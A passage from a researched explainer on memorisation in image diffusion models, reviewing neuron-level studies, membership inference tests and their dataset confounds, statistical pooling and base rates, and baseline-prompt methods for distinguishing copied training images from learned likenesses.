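Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation is not local. For one memorised image, they started from 100 random sets of vectors, and all 100 led to a copy. The successful vectors were even further apart than the random ones they started from. At the first denoising step, activity varied about as much across these 100 triggers as it did across prompts for 100 different images. NeMo and Wanda also each selected different weights when applied to different triggers for the same image. Wanda's selections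 overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlapped by more than 80% outside the first layer, but mainly because it selected few or no neurons in those layers, and two empty lists counted as a perfect match.

These tests are less decisive than the recovery of the images. The triggers were further apart than ordinary prompts are, so some of the variety in activity must come from variety in the input. The tests also compared activity only at the first step, and different routes through the network could still converge later. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that many triggers may steer the network towards the same memorised internal state.

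Their own remedy retrains all the weights on similar but different pictures, using fresh triggers as it goes. Afterwards, adjusted vectors could recover only 2% of the memorised images. This shows that changing the whole network is enough to remove them, though perhaps a smaller change in the right place would be too. (Small LoRA add-ons did not work.)

The two sets of results are compatible if the few neurons NeMo finds are necessary for producing a stored image from its original caption, but not from other inputs. Neither study found a neuron that marks pictures as training images.

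This work is hard to repeat on newer models. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts, because developers of later models curated their data more carefully and removed duplicates. None of the attention or neuron studies described here covers an image model from 2025 or 2026.

### Spiky activity

NeMo's list of neurons differs from image to image, but the pattern of activity might still show a general sign of memorisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* that copies produce large, "spiky" activity in a few neurons, while new pictures produce activity spread more evenly over many. Their detector uses this difference and does not need the prompt.

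They derived the idea from a very small network with one hidden layer. It removes noise from a picture $x$ by calculating

$$h(x)=\max(0,\,W_1^{\top}x),\qquad f(x)=W_2\,h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activity of the hidden units and $f(x)$ is the cleaned picture. Suppose there are at least as many hidden units as training pictures, and the pictures are different enough that the dot product of any two is negative. One solution that training can reach then gives unit $i$ a scaled copy of training picture $x_i$ as its weights, so that its activity is

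$$h_i(x)=\max(0,\;r_i\,x_i^{\top}x)$$

with a positive scaling factor $r_i$. A slightly noisy version of $x_i$ activates unit $i$ strongly and the other units barely or not at all. The second layer then multiplies this activity by the same stored picture, which produces a copy.

With many similar pictures and fewer units, the weights instead capture patterns that the pictures share, and each picture activates many units. Zhang and colleagues saw both outcomes when they trained the small network on photographs of faces. With 5 faces, the weights looked like the faces, and with 10,000 they showed general features. The researchers also report spiky activity for copies in much larger models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a diffusion transformer.

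Spikiness is the most promising of these signs, since it is a single property that very different memorised images could share. But the small network does not use it as a sign of memorisation. When unit $i$ is active, the second layer produces picture $i$, and nothing in the network calculates how spiky the activity is overall. Larger networks might calculate this, but that would need a separate test.

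Zhang and colleagues altered the internal activity of real models by adding vectors that change a picture's content. New pictures were easy to change this way but copies were not, which confirms that the two kinds of picture depend on the activity differently. To find out whether the model uses spikiness, researchers would have to change the spikiness without changing the content.

The theory also predicts that spikiness will not identify most training images, since a training image that resembles many others should produce the same balanced activity as a new picture of that kind.

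### Copied images and ordinary members

The other signals have the same limitation, as their comparison prompts show. About 500 of the "non-memorised" prompts that Wen and colleagues used were LAION captions, and Stable Diffusion probably trained on many of the paired images. A low score for those captions counts as a correct result in their test. Hintersdorf and colleagues likewise set their threshold for memorisation using 50,000 LAION prompts that they treated as ordinary.

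These methods therefore separate training images that the model copies from those it does not, and the better they work, the less they respond to the ones it does not copy. A representation of membership would have to group both kinds together and separate them from images outside the training data.

Most of the signals also describe a prompt rather than an image. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model trained on one drawing would first have to guess its caption. If the model had trained on the drawing without storing a copy, even the right caption would probably give a normal score.

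### The missing experiment

A direct test would look for a difference inside the network between ordinary training pictures and matched pictures left out of training, then change that difference. A developer would assemble many pairs of similar pictures and choose at random which one from each pair to train on, as with the coin-flip pairs described earlier for chatbots. The developer would also have to remove copies and near duplicates of the unused pictures from the training data, since these could make an unused picture look like a training picture.

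After training, researchers would add the same noise to both pictures in a pair and give them to the network with an empty prompt, so that no caption could provide a clue. They would record the activity $h$ in one layer and train a simple probe to estimate the probability of membership:

$$P(\text{member}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h+b)}}$$

The vector $u$ is the direction in the activity that best separates members from non-members, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers would then test the probe on new pairs. A probe trained on landscapes and portraits should also work on photographs of shoes. The researchers would need to report results for pictures that appeared once in training separately from results for those that appeared often, because a few heavily repeated images could otherwise account for the whole result.

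Even a weak signal would be interesting. With 10,000 test pictures, half of them from the training data, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so a result of 52% would be very unlikely to occur by chance. That accuracy would still be useless to an artist asking about one picture. If the probe failed, a more complicated pattern of activity might still show whether a picture was in the training data.

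The next step would be to remove the direction that the probe found. If $\hat u$ is $u$ scaled to length 1, the altered activity is

$$h'=h-(\hat u\cdot h)\,\hat u$$

The network would continue its calculation from $h'$, with the same picture and noise as before. The researchers would measure how much better it predicts the noise on members than on non-members:

$$G=\mathbb{E}[L\mid\text{non-member}]-\mathbb{E}[L\mid\text{member}]$$

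where $L$ is the error on one picture. If the network uses the variable to draw on what it retains of its training images, $G$ should shrink while the error on non-members stays about the same. If both errors rise equally, the researchers have only damaged the network. Removing random directions, or directions that track fame or artistic style, would show how much of the effect is specific to membership.

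Researchers could also strengthen or weaken the same direction while the model generates pictures. With the prompt and seed fixed, near copies should become more or less common without a general change in subject or quality. Switching off the neurons that NeMo identifies stops the copying, which is half of such a test. The other half would be to increase a variable and find that the model relies more on training images it does not normally copy.

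No published study appears to combine a probe of this kind with an intervention. The nearest work is Liang and You (2024), *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*. Their benchmark covers classifiers trained to recognise members from a network's internal activity or its gradients, which are the changes in the weights that would reduce the error on a picture. It draws members and non-members from similar sources where possible and tests the methods on pictures not used to tune them. Methods that had looked successful in earlier tests did much worse.

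This is discouraging for the probe, although the benchmark was designed to measure detection, not how the model uses the information. Gradients are also poor evidence of an internal variable. A network does not calculate them when it generates a picture, so a classifier that succeeded with them could be detecting a trace in the weights that plays no part in generation.

Kohaku-XL-Epsilon, one of the models in the benchmark, would suit a first attempt at the full experiment. Its developer took Stable Diffusion XL and trained it further on 5.2 million comic images for one pass. Liang and You drew members from those images and non-members from the unused part of the same collection. Researchers could train a probe on this model's activity without training a new generator, but they would have to allow for the fact that the original Stable Diffusion XL may already have been trained on some of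 the unused comics.

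## Statistical tests for whether an image was in the training set

An auditor can use membership inference to test whether a model trained on a particular picture, without searching for a variable inside the model. Training lowers a model's error on the pictures it uses, so a picture with an unusually low error is more likely to have been in the training set.

### Measuring the prediction error

The simplest test repeats one step of training without changing the weights. The auditor adds known noise to the picture, gives the mixture to the network, and measures how far the network's prediction is from the noise. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, used light noise, from step 100 of 1,000, and averaged the error over five noise draws:

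$$S(x_0)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\lVert \epsilon_k-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{(k)},t,c)\rVert^2,\qquad t=100$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is one draw of noise and $x_t^{(k)}$ is the compressed picture $x_0$ mixed with that noise. The auditor calls the picture a member if $S$ is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the auditor catches more members but also flags more non-members, so researchers usually report the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate.

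Heavy noise would make a worse test, because it would leave hardly anything of the picture. Even with light noise, a low error may only mean that the picture is easy to denoise. A network can separate noise from a clear sky more accurately than from a crowded market, whether or not it trained on either picture.

A better test would check whether the model's error on a picture is lower than that of similar models that did not train on it. Carlini and colleagues did this with 16 extra models and identified 71% of training images at a 1% false positive rate. Dubiński and colleagues estimate that a single extra model for Stable Diffusion would cost about $600,000.

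Success at such a test proves a membership trace, not a membership representation, because the network never receives the result.

Training images become harder to detect as the training set grows. In *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Grossklags and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on part of a collection and used other pictures from the same collection as non-members. Their test compares the original picture with the model's unfinished pictures at several denoising steps, and it doesn't require access to the weights. With 20,000 celebrity faces in the training set, the test identified 51.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. That detection rate fell to 34.1% with 30,000 faces and 6.1% with 40,000. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.6% to 4.5% as the training set grew.

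### Measuring preserved structure

A network that trains on hundreds of millions of pictures can't retain every pixel, but it might retain something of their outlines and layout. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Structural Memorization*, based a test on this idea. They do not add random noise. At each step, the network's own prediction moves the picture a little further towards noise:

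$$x_{t+50}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+50}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+50}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the clean picture that the prediction implies. The same picture therefore always gives the same result. After two such steps, the autoencoder expands the grid into a picture again, and the software compares it with the original using structural similarity, a score based on brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Members kept more of their structure than non-members on average, and the gap was widest around step 100.

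On Stable Diffusion 1.1, this test identified 51.2% of members at 1% false positives, while a test of plain prediction error identified 31.0%. It also worked with machine-written captions, which would help an artist who does not know what caption a developer used. On a related model, changing the guidance weight from 0 to 5 barely changed the results. Rotating the pictures by 10 degrees lowered the share of members identified on that model from 57.5% to 42.0%, and corrupting a tenth of the pixels lowered it to 20.5%.

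Zhu and colleagues also reported that their test identified 24.2% of members for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 25.7% for version 1.5. These rates are surprisingly high, because the same kind of test identified only 6.1% when the training set held 40,000 faces, and Stable Diffusion's training set was thousands of times larger. Stable Diffusion also differs in that it learns from captions, but at least part of the difference in rates has a simpler explanation.

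### Detecting the dataset instead of membership

For Stable Diffusion, both studies took their members from LAION and their non-members from COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers assembled to train object-recognition software. Zhu and colleagues describe the two as similarly distributed, but they drew their members from a part of LAION selected for high resolution, visual appeal and a low chance of a watermark. COCO has 80 object categories and captions written by human annotators, whereas LAION's captions come from web pages.

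A model trained on millions of attractive web pictures will probably also predict noise well on attractive web pictures it never trained on. Its error could therefore be lower on LAION pictures than on COCO photographs even if training on a particular picture had no effect. The test would then separate the two collections, and the researchers would count every LAION picture it flagged as a correctly identified training picture.

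In an earlier study, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Text-to-image Generation Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2022) used an AI model to caption each picture and gave the caption to an image generator. They trained classifiers on the results to distinguish members (faces from LAION) from non-members (faces from COCO). One classifier received only a vector summarising the generated picture, so it could not compare that picture with the original, yet it was right 83.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues intended it to detect the higher quality of pictures generated from members' captions, but it could also have learned what LAION faces typically look like. A classifier that measured the distance between the generated picture and the original reached 98.0%. The same method reached 99.9% on DALL-E mini, an older generator, with a similar mismatch between members and non-members.

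Another reason to doubt the 51.2% that Li and colleagues report is that many of their "members" were probably never used in training. They drew them at random from the 2.32 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. By the step counts and batch size on the model card, the two stages of training for Stable Diffusion 1.1 can have used at most about 655 million different pictures, or 28% of that number, though the share is higher if it includes unused entries that duplicate used ones. A test that flags half of the "members" is therefore probably responding partly to something other than membership.

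### A fairer comparison

Dubiński and colleagues tried to remove this confound with an image set called LAION-mi. They took their non-members from the part of LAION-5B whose captions LAION had machine-translated into English from other languages. Members and non-members therefore came from the same web archive and had passed the same threshold for visual appeal.

Many pictures appear on both English and non-English pages, so a supposed non-member could be a copy of a training image. For each candidate, Dubiński and colleagues searched LAION for up to 40 of the most similar pictures and discarded the candidate if any English entry was too close. This removed about 75% of the candidates. They then checked 300 of the remaining pictures by eye and found no duplicates. When a sample of $n$ contains no cases, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, so the rate of duplicates here is probably below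 1%.

The captions were also a problem, because machine translation has its own style. A simple classifier given only the captions, without access to Stable Diffusion, could tell members from non-members 90% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues therefore kept only the members that the classifier mistook for non-members, trained a new classifier on the result, and repeated the process. After three rounds, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance.

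After this filtering, the two groups of pictures match well but not perfectly. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections, the gap between them fell from 13.9 to 8.9, compared with about 7.0 between random halves of a single group. The remaining difference could explain part of the weak signal that the tests still detect.

| Study and test | Model | Non-members | Members caught at 1% false positives |
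|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, unfinished pictures | SD 1.4 | COCO | 24.2% |
| Li and colleagues, plain error | SD 1.1 | COCO | 31.0% |
| Li and colleagues, structure | SD 1.1 | COCO | 51.2% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, plain error | SD 1.4 | Matched LAION | 1.9% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, best of 12 tests | SD 1.4 | Matched LAION | 2.5% |

Random guessing would catch 1%. The two plain-error tests are the closest to a direct comparison, and the share of members caught falls from 31.0% to 1.9% between them. This drop does not measure the confound exactly, because the model versions and settings differ. Dubiński and colleagues' members may also include some pictures that were never used in training, which would lower their figures. But even if half of the members were never used, the best test would have caught only about 4% of the real ones. This agrees with the poor results on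 Liang and You's benchmark.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new pictures, can also make a test look better than it is. Researchers know for certain which pictures are members and which are not, but the model may fit the new pictures very closely. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 633 pictures of Pokémon and held back 200. The plain-error test then identified 80.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and the best variant identified 99.5%.

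### Image-to-image generation

Most of these tests need the model's weights or its unfinished pictures, which the owner of a closed model may not provide. *GenAI Confessions* (Bohacek and Farid, 2025) uses only an ordinary image-to-image feature, which alters a user's picture to fit a prompt. A strength setting controls how much of the original remains. On Stable Diffusion, a strength of 0 returns the original, and a strength of 1 uses only the prompt. Bohacek and Farid expect the output to stay closer to the original if the model was trained on it.

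The test generates 10 pictures at each of six strengths and uses DreamSim to measure how far each one is from the original. DreamSim is a network that scores, from 0 to 1, how different two pictures look to people. The test keeps the smallest distance at each strength, which gives six numbers per tested picture. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then uses these numbers to predict whether the picture was in the training set.

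To obtain well-matched members and non-members, Bohacek and Farid photographed objects and scenes around San Francisco Bay with a smartphone over two days in July 2024. Their dataset, STROLL, has 100 pairs of similar pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 steps on one picture from each pair, using captions of about 15 words written by ChatGPT-4o. Both groups of pictures have the same camera and season, and neither group could have been in the model's original training data, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 is older than the photographs.

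Outsiders rarely know the captions a developer used in training. Bohacek and Farid therefore repeated the test with new captions for the members, which they asked ChatGPT-4o to make distinctly different from the old ones. The table gives the gap between members and non-members in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large.

| Strength | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
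|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training caption | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Alternative caption | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The gap shrinks by about a quarter at the higher strengths but remains large, so the test does not depend on knowing the exact caption. The gap is largest where the original photograph has the least influence on the output. At full strength, the model receives only the caption and noise, so the test measures whether the fine-tuned model produces something close to the photograph when given a description of it. At low strengths, the output stays close to any original, so the gap nearly disappears.

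Bohacek and Farid also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used 74 of the memorised images Carlini and colleagues had found. For Midjourney 6, a commercial generator, they used 10 well-known images that it appeared to have memorised.

| Model | Members | Non-members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned | 100 STROLL photographs | 100 matched photographs and 100 AI pictures | 85% accuracy; 74% of members caught at 1% false positives |
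| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74 memorised images | 74 pictures by DALL-E 2 from the same captions | 93% accuracy; 90% caught at 1% false positives |
| Midjourney 6 | 10 apparently memorised images | 10 pictures by Stable Diffusion 3 from the same captions | Output closer to members on average; no test of single pictures |

The classifier used for Stable Diffusion 1.4 had been trained on STROLL, so it was applied to a different model and different pictures from those used in its training. It could not be used on Midjourney because Midjourney has a different strength scale.

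The captions of memorised images already make the model produce near copies, which makes the results on those images less impressive. At full strength, the output is close to the stored image and therefore far from any control picture with the same caption. This is enough to produce a large gap, even without subtler traces of training. The controls for these two models were also AI-generated, while the members were not. This could be a confound, although in the STROLL experiment AI-generated non-members gave distances similar to those for real non-members.

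The false-positive rates are also uncertain. Each STROLL test used a random fifth of the data, with about 40 non-members. One false alarm among 40 is a rate of 2.5%, so a 1% limit allows none. The 74 controls for Stable Diffusion 1.4 have the same problem.

Bohacek and Farid write that their method also applies to ordinary training images that the model has not memorised. Their only evidence for this is the fine-tuned model, which was tested immediately after being fine-tuned on just 100 photographs. When they increased the fine-tuning to 1,000 steps, the output stayed close to the members at almost every strength, which suggests that the model had memorised them. For a picture that Stable Diffusion used only once or twice among hundreds of millions, the result might be closer to what Dubiński and colleagues found when they generated pictures from members' captions and compared them with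 the originals. That test caught 12.0% of members on the fine-tuned Pokémon model but only 0.35% on the original model, which is worse than guessing. Running the image-to-image test on LAION-mi would better show whether it works on such pictures.

### Feeding a model its own output

A single alteration may be too small to show a difference between members and non-members, but repeating it could make the difference grow. In June 2026, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, presented a test that feeds each output back into the model as the next input:

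$$Z_0=x,\qquad Z_{j+1}=G(Z_j)$$

Here $x$ is the picture under test and $G$ is one round of alteration. For a diffusion model, each round adds a fixed amount of noise and then removes it. A model that predicts tokens instead replaces some of the picture's tokens. The settings stay the same in every round, and the model receives the original only in the first.

Pictures from the training set tended to stay near where they started, which Łapacz and Pawlak call *anchored*. Other pictures were more often *drifting*, which means they lost their particular details and moved towards pictures in the training set. In both cases, the distance from the original rises and then levels off. A simple curve of this shape is

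$$\delta_j=\delta_\infty\,(1-\lambda^{\,j})$$

where $\delta_j$ is the distance after $j$ rounds, $\delta_\infty$ is the level it approaches, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly it gets there. Small values of both indicate strong anchoring. Many pictures fall somewhere in between.

This behaviour is consistent with the mathematics of a network that has fitted its training data closely. If such a network receives a training picture with a little noise added, its best estimate of the clean picture is the training picture itself, so another round changes almost nothing. If it receives an unfamiliar picture, its best estimate moves slightly towards similar training pictures, and these small changes add up over repeated rounds.

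Łapacz and Pawlak checked this in a small experiment with CIFAR-10. They trained networks of the same design on between 100 and 10,000 pictures, with 400 passes through each set, and then ran 40 rounds on members and non-members. Non-members moved 1.5 to 2 times as far as members, and more than 90% of non-members finished closer to the training set than they had started. At a 5% false positive rate, a classifier identified 43% of members using the distance after one round and 99% using the distances from 15 rounds.

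They also tested a larger model, trained on ImageNet, by covering part of each picture before the first round. When 60% of a picture was hidden, they compared the final output with the original and ten other pictures of the same class. The original was the closest match for 31% of members and 7% of non-members, compared with 9% expected from guessing. The model had therefore retained something about particular pictures, beyond what their class looks like.

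For their main results, Łapacz and Pawlak added measurements from these repeated rounds to existing tests. In 118 of 122 combinations of test and model, this increased the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate. Of the 122 combinations, 88 involve language models and 34 involve image models. The share increased in 33 of the 34 image model combinations. The table gives some of their results.

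| Image model | Training data | Plain error, before and after | Strongest existing test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-MoE-XL (diffusion) | ImageNet | 1.4% → 26.7% | 74.8% → 77.0% |
| RAR-XXL (tokens) | ImageNet | 5.9% → 9.0% | 44.4% → 47.3% |
| VAR-d30 (tokens) | ImageNet | 3.5% → 6.6% | 92.0% → 92.5% |
| U-ViT (diffusion, with captions) | COCO | 2.0% → 3.3% | 5.9% → 8.7% |

Weak tests gain much more than strong ones, which suggests that the strong tests already detect much of the same trace. Łapacz and Pawlak also spent the same amount of computing on separate, slightly altered copies of each picture. This lowered the strongest test's result on DiT-MoE-XL from 74.8% to 72.3%, so the gains don't come just from using the model more often.

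The members and non-members come from the official training and test portions of the same datasets, so this study largely avoids the mismatch between LAION and COCO. But its image models are a poor guide to generators trained on web images. Most generate an image from an ImageNet class label, and developers trained the token models on the same images 250 to 400 times, whereas Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on most of its images only a few times. The only model that takes written prompts is U-ViT, which has just 141 million weights and gained little. The RAR models date from 2025 but are research models, not commercial products. The classifier must also be trained on known members and non-members, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

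Anchoring, like a low prediction error, is a trace measured from outside the network. The software compares the latest picture with the original, but the network receives only the latest picture in each round and stores no record of how far the picture has moved.

### Pooling evidence over many pictures

An illustrator with 500 drawings online may care more about whether a developer used the collection than about any one drawing. *Dataset inference* tests for this by averaging the scores of many pictures and comparing the result with the average for pictures the model cannot have used. Averaging partly cancels out chance differences between pictures, which makes a small but consistent difference easier to detect.

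Suppose that members score 0.2 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. The two groups overlap so much that the score of a single picture is almost useless. With $n$ pictures in each group, the expected difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

$$z=0.2\sqrt{n/2}$$

A one-sided test at the 1% significance level needs a $z$ of about 2.33, which this formula reaches at about 270 pictures in each group. Even then, the test would succeed only about half the time, because the observed difference varies around the expected one.

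One such method is CDI (copyrighted data identification), which Dubiński and three colleagues published in 2025. It combines several tests and checks whether the result for the whole set is statistically significant. Łapacz and Pawlak found that adding their repeated rounds reduced the number of examples needed to reach 1% significance in 61 of 86 combinations of test and model, made no difference in 23, and slightly increased the number in 2. Some combinations that had needed 300 to 500 examples then needed fewer than 150.

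Pooling does not remove the problem of mismatched non-members, and can make it worse. If the illustrator compares her published drawings with unpublished sketches, the sketches may score differently because they are rougher. With enough drawings, this consistent difference would become highly significant even if the developer had used none of them. She would do better to compare published and unpublished finished drawings of the same kind and period.

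### What a positive result means for one picture

Even a well-calibrated test can be misleading about a single picture, because its reliability depends on how common members are among the pictures under test. Suppose a test catches 5% of members at 1% false positives, which is better than anything Dubiński and colleagues achieved on LAION-mi. If a share $p$ of the candidates are members, the probability that a flagged picture is one is

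$$P(\text{member}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.05\,p}{0.05\,p+0.01\,(1-p)}$$

If half of 10,000 candidate images are members of the training set, the test flags 250 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, so a flagged image has an 83% chance of being a member. If only one candidate in a hundred is a member, the same test flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so a flagged image has only about a 5% chance of being a member.

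Research benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of members and non-members, which is the more favourable case. The share of members an auditor should assume when testing a real picture depends on other evidence. A picture that appears in LAION's public list has a fairly high chance of having been used in Stable Diffusion, before any test is run. For a closed model with no public list, an auditor can only guess the share, and two auditors who guess differently could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

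A negative result is weak evidence that an image was not in the training set. If half the candidate images were in the set, an image that the test does not flag still has a 49% chance of having been in it, because the test misses 95% of training images. A developer could not use a negative result to show that it had left out an artist's work.

A lower false-positive rate would help, but it is hard to verify. If one candidate picture in a hundred is a member and a test catches 5% of members, the test would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% for a flagged picture to have even a 50% chance of being a member. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an auditor would have to test about 6,000 well-matched non-members without a false alarm, by the same rule that Dubiński and colleagues used for duplicates.

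## Baseline prompts: telling a memorised image from a known concept

A near copy is better evidence about one picture than any of these statistical tests, but it is easy to mistake a good likeness for a copy. Suppose a user types a poet's name and gets a convincing portrait of her. The model may have stored one photograph, or it may have learned her face from hundreds of photographs and drawn a new picture. It is often impossible to tell which from the portrait alone, because most head-and-shoulders portraits of the same person look alike.

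Pictures from several slightly different prompts are more informative. A memorised photograph usually reappears with the same coat, background and lighting, and often only for particular wording. If the model has concept knowledge of the poet, her face should stay recognisable when the wording changes, while the coat and background vary from seed to seed.

### Six prompts on the same seeds

In this invented example, a photographer suspects that a generator has stored her picture of the poet Marta Quennell, which many websites used with the caption "Marta Quennell accepts the 2011 Harwick Prize". She runs six prompts in the order below, with the same 50 seeds and settings each time.

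| Prompt | Example | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected caption | "Marta Quennell accepts the 2011 Harwick Prize" | Nothing alone; it gives the rate that needs explaining |
| Paraphrase | "Poet Marta Quennell being handed an award at Harwick in 2011" | If copies stop: that the caption's meaning is enough to produce them |
| Name alone | "Marta Quennell" | If varied portraits appear: that the model can draw her only by copying this photograph |
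| Description without the name | "A grey-haired woman in a green coat holding a glass trophy" | If copies stop: that a description of the scene leads to the picture |
| Matched caption absent from the data | "Marta Quennell accepts the 2014 Dunmore Prize" | If copies stop: that the copy score flags any picture of her at a prize-giving |
| Invented name | "Tessa Valmorrow accepts the 2011 Harwick Prize" | If the likeness disappears: that people would recognise Quennell in any picture of a prize-winner |

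An image that keeps appearing when the prompt is paraphrased can still be a copy. Bohacek and Farid's fine-tuned model produced images close to its training photographs even when given alternative captions. When the photographer prompts with the description, she should look for details she left out of it. She learns nothing from getting a green coat she asked for, but if the same crooked banner appears behind the woman each time, the model probably supplied it from a stored picture.

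The matched caption is the hardest baseline prompt to choose, because it must not be in the training data. For Stable Diffusion 1, a researcher can search LAION's captions to check that hers isn't there. For a closed model, she could write a caption about an event that took place after the developer collected the data, or one that never took place, but she still couldn't be certain that the data contained no similar caption.

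Names used in baseline prompts also need checking. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, measured how well Stable Diffusion draws people who appear more or less often in its training data. In the paper's 2024 version, they counted only 172 pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton, but the model drew her far better than it drew people with similar counts. Her likeness score was 0.26, against 0.01 and 0.04 for two of those people. Another 12,177 pictures used the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector. An invented name one letter away from a famous one could fail as a baseline for the same reason.

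*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) found that artists' names often had little or no effect on the style of images from two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, even in simple prompts. The researchers suggest that the developers may have filtered the training data, and that the models may still be able to produce the style if the user describes it. If the name alone fails on such a model, the photographer can't conclude that the model hasn't learned the subject, which is another reason to include a description.

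Su and colleagues also ran their own baseline on older models. They generated pictures with an artist's name in the prompt, then used the same seed and prompt without the name. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between the pictures in each pair. A lower number means the name changed the picture more.

| Model | Simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
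| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 |

The name has less influence in a complex prompt because the prompt contains many other words. But deleting the name also shortens the prompt, so these figures include any effect of having fewer words. Replacing the name with an invented one avoids this problem.

### Scoring copies and likenesses separately

The photographer needs two scores for each picture. For copying, she compares it with her photograph, using a copy-detection score and a threshold she chose in advance. For recognisability, she asks people who don't know the prompt whether the picture shows Quennell, and gives them photographs of Quennell and of similar-looking strangers for comparison. A single score would mix up copying and recognisability. Carlini and colleagues' portrait of Barack Obama would score high only for recognisability, and a copied sofa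 only for copying.

Software can do most of the judging if its scores match people's ratings. For the 2024 version of *How Many Images Does It Take?*, 15 people rated generated faces of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 for similarity to real photographs. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the software's likeness scores. For artistic styles the correlation was 0.91, but only one art expert did the rating. The choice of software also matters, because the face-recognition network the researchers tried first was poor at telling apart people in some demographic groups and so gave those groups very different scores.

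Likeness scores also mean little without a baseline. Artists who hardly appear in the training data still scored about 0.2 for style, while people who hardly appear in it scored about 0 for their faces. A style score of 0.2 is therefore roughly what an unknown artist would get.

### Two invented cases

Suppose the photographer's results are as follows. These numbers are invented, as are those of the second case.

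| Prompt | Near copies in 50 pictures |
|---|---|
| Suspected caption | 31 |
| Paraphrase | 4 |
| Matched caption absent from the data | 1 |

The copying rate is 62% for the suspected caption and 2% for the matched one, a difference of 60 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ pictures, is

$$p_1-p_2\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

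which here gives 60 ± 14, or about 46 to 74 points. The formula treats the two sets of pictures as independent, although they share seeds. Allowing for this would change the interval by about a point at most.

This is strong evidence that the model has memorised the photograph. A tendency to draw Quennell at prize-givings would also have affected the pictures made from the matched caption, and a lenient copy score would have flagged more of them. If web search was off, the photograph or a copy of it must have been in the training data.

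The paraphrase is harder to interpret. The drop from 31 copies to 4 shows the exact wording matters a lot. But the difference between 4 and 1 could easily be luck, since two prompts with the same copying rate would give a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The photographer should also look at the one copy from the matched caption. It may be a false alarm by the software, or the words the two captions share may sometimes be enough to produce her photograph.

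She should also report how many captions she tried. If the software wrongly flags 2% of pictures, about one caption in 56 will produce four or more false copies among 50 pictures, though practically none will produce 31. Someone who tests a hundred captions should expect one or two with at least four false copies, and could mistake their results for weak memorisation.

In the second case, another photographer tests a portrait of a well-known cellist. The photographer generates 50 pictures from the suspected caption and 50 from a paraphrase. Judges recognise the cellist in 40 of the first set and 38 of the second, and none of the pictures is a near copy. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from −12 to 20, so there is no sign that the exact caption matters. If the judges rarely pick the cellist when the prompt has an invented name, the model has concept knowledge of him.

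If none of 50 pictures is a copy, the true copying rate for that caption is probably below 3/50, or 6%, but it may not be zero. A model that copied the portrait 1% of the time would produce no copies in about 60% of 50-seed tests. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the photographer would need about 3,000 seeds with no copies.

Even a much tighter limit would not show that the portrait was absent from training, because models do not copy most of the images they train on. Suppose that the photographer starts with a 50% chance that her portrait was in the data, and that the test would produce a copy for 0.03% of training images (roughly the rate in Carlini and colleagues' search) and never for other images. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a test without copies is

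$$\frac{0.9997\times 0.5}{0.9997\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}\approx 49.99\%$$

so she has learned almost nothing. The model must have learned the cellist's face from some pictures, and hers may have been one of them.

### The neighbour's cabin and the woman among the monsters

Baseline prompts could have helped to explain a result that a DALL-E 2 user reported in 2022. The user wrote under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* that "Dall-E knows locations". They had uploaded a watercolour of their family's cabin on a lake and asked for a variation, and they said the result was literally the cabin next door, a few hundred feet away.

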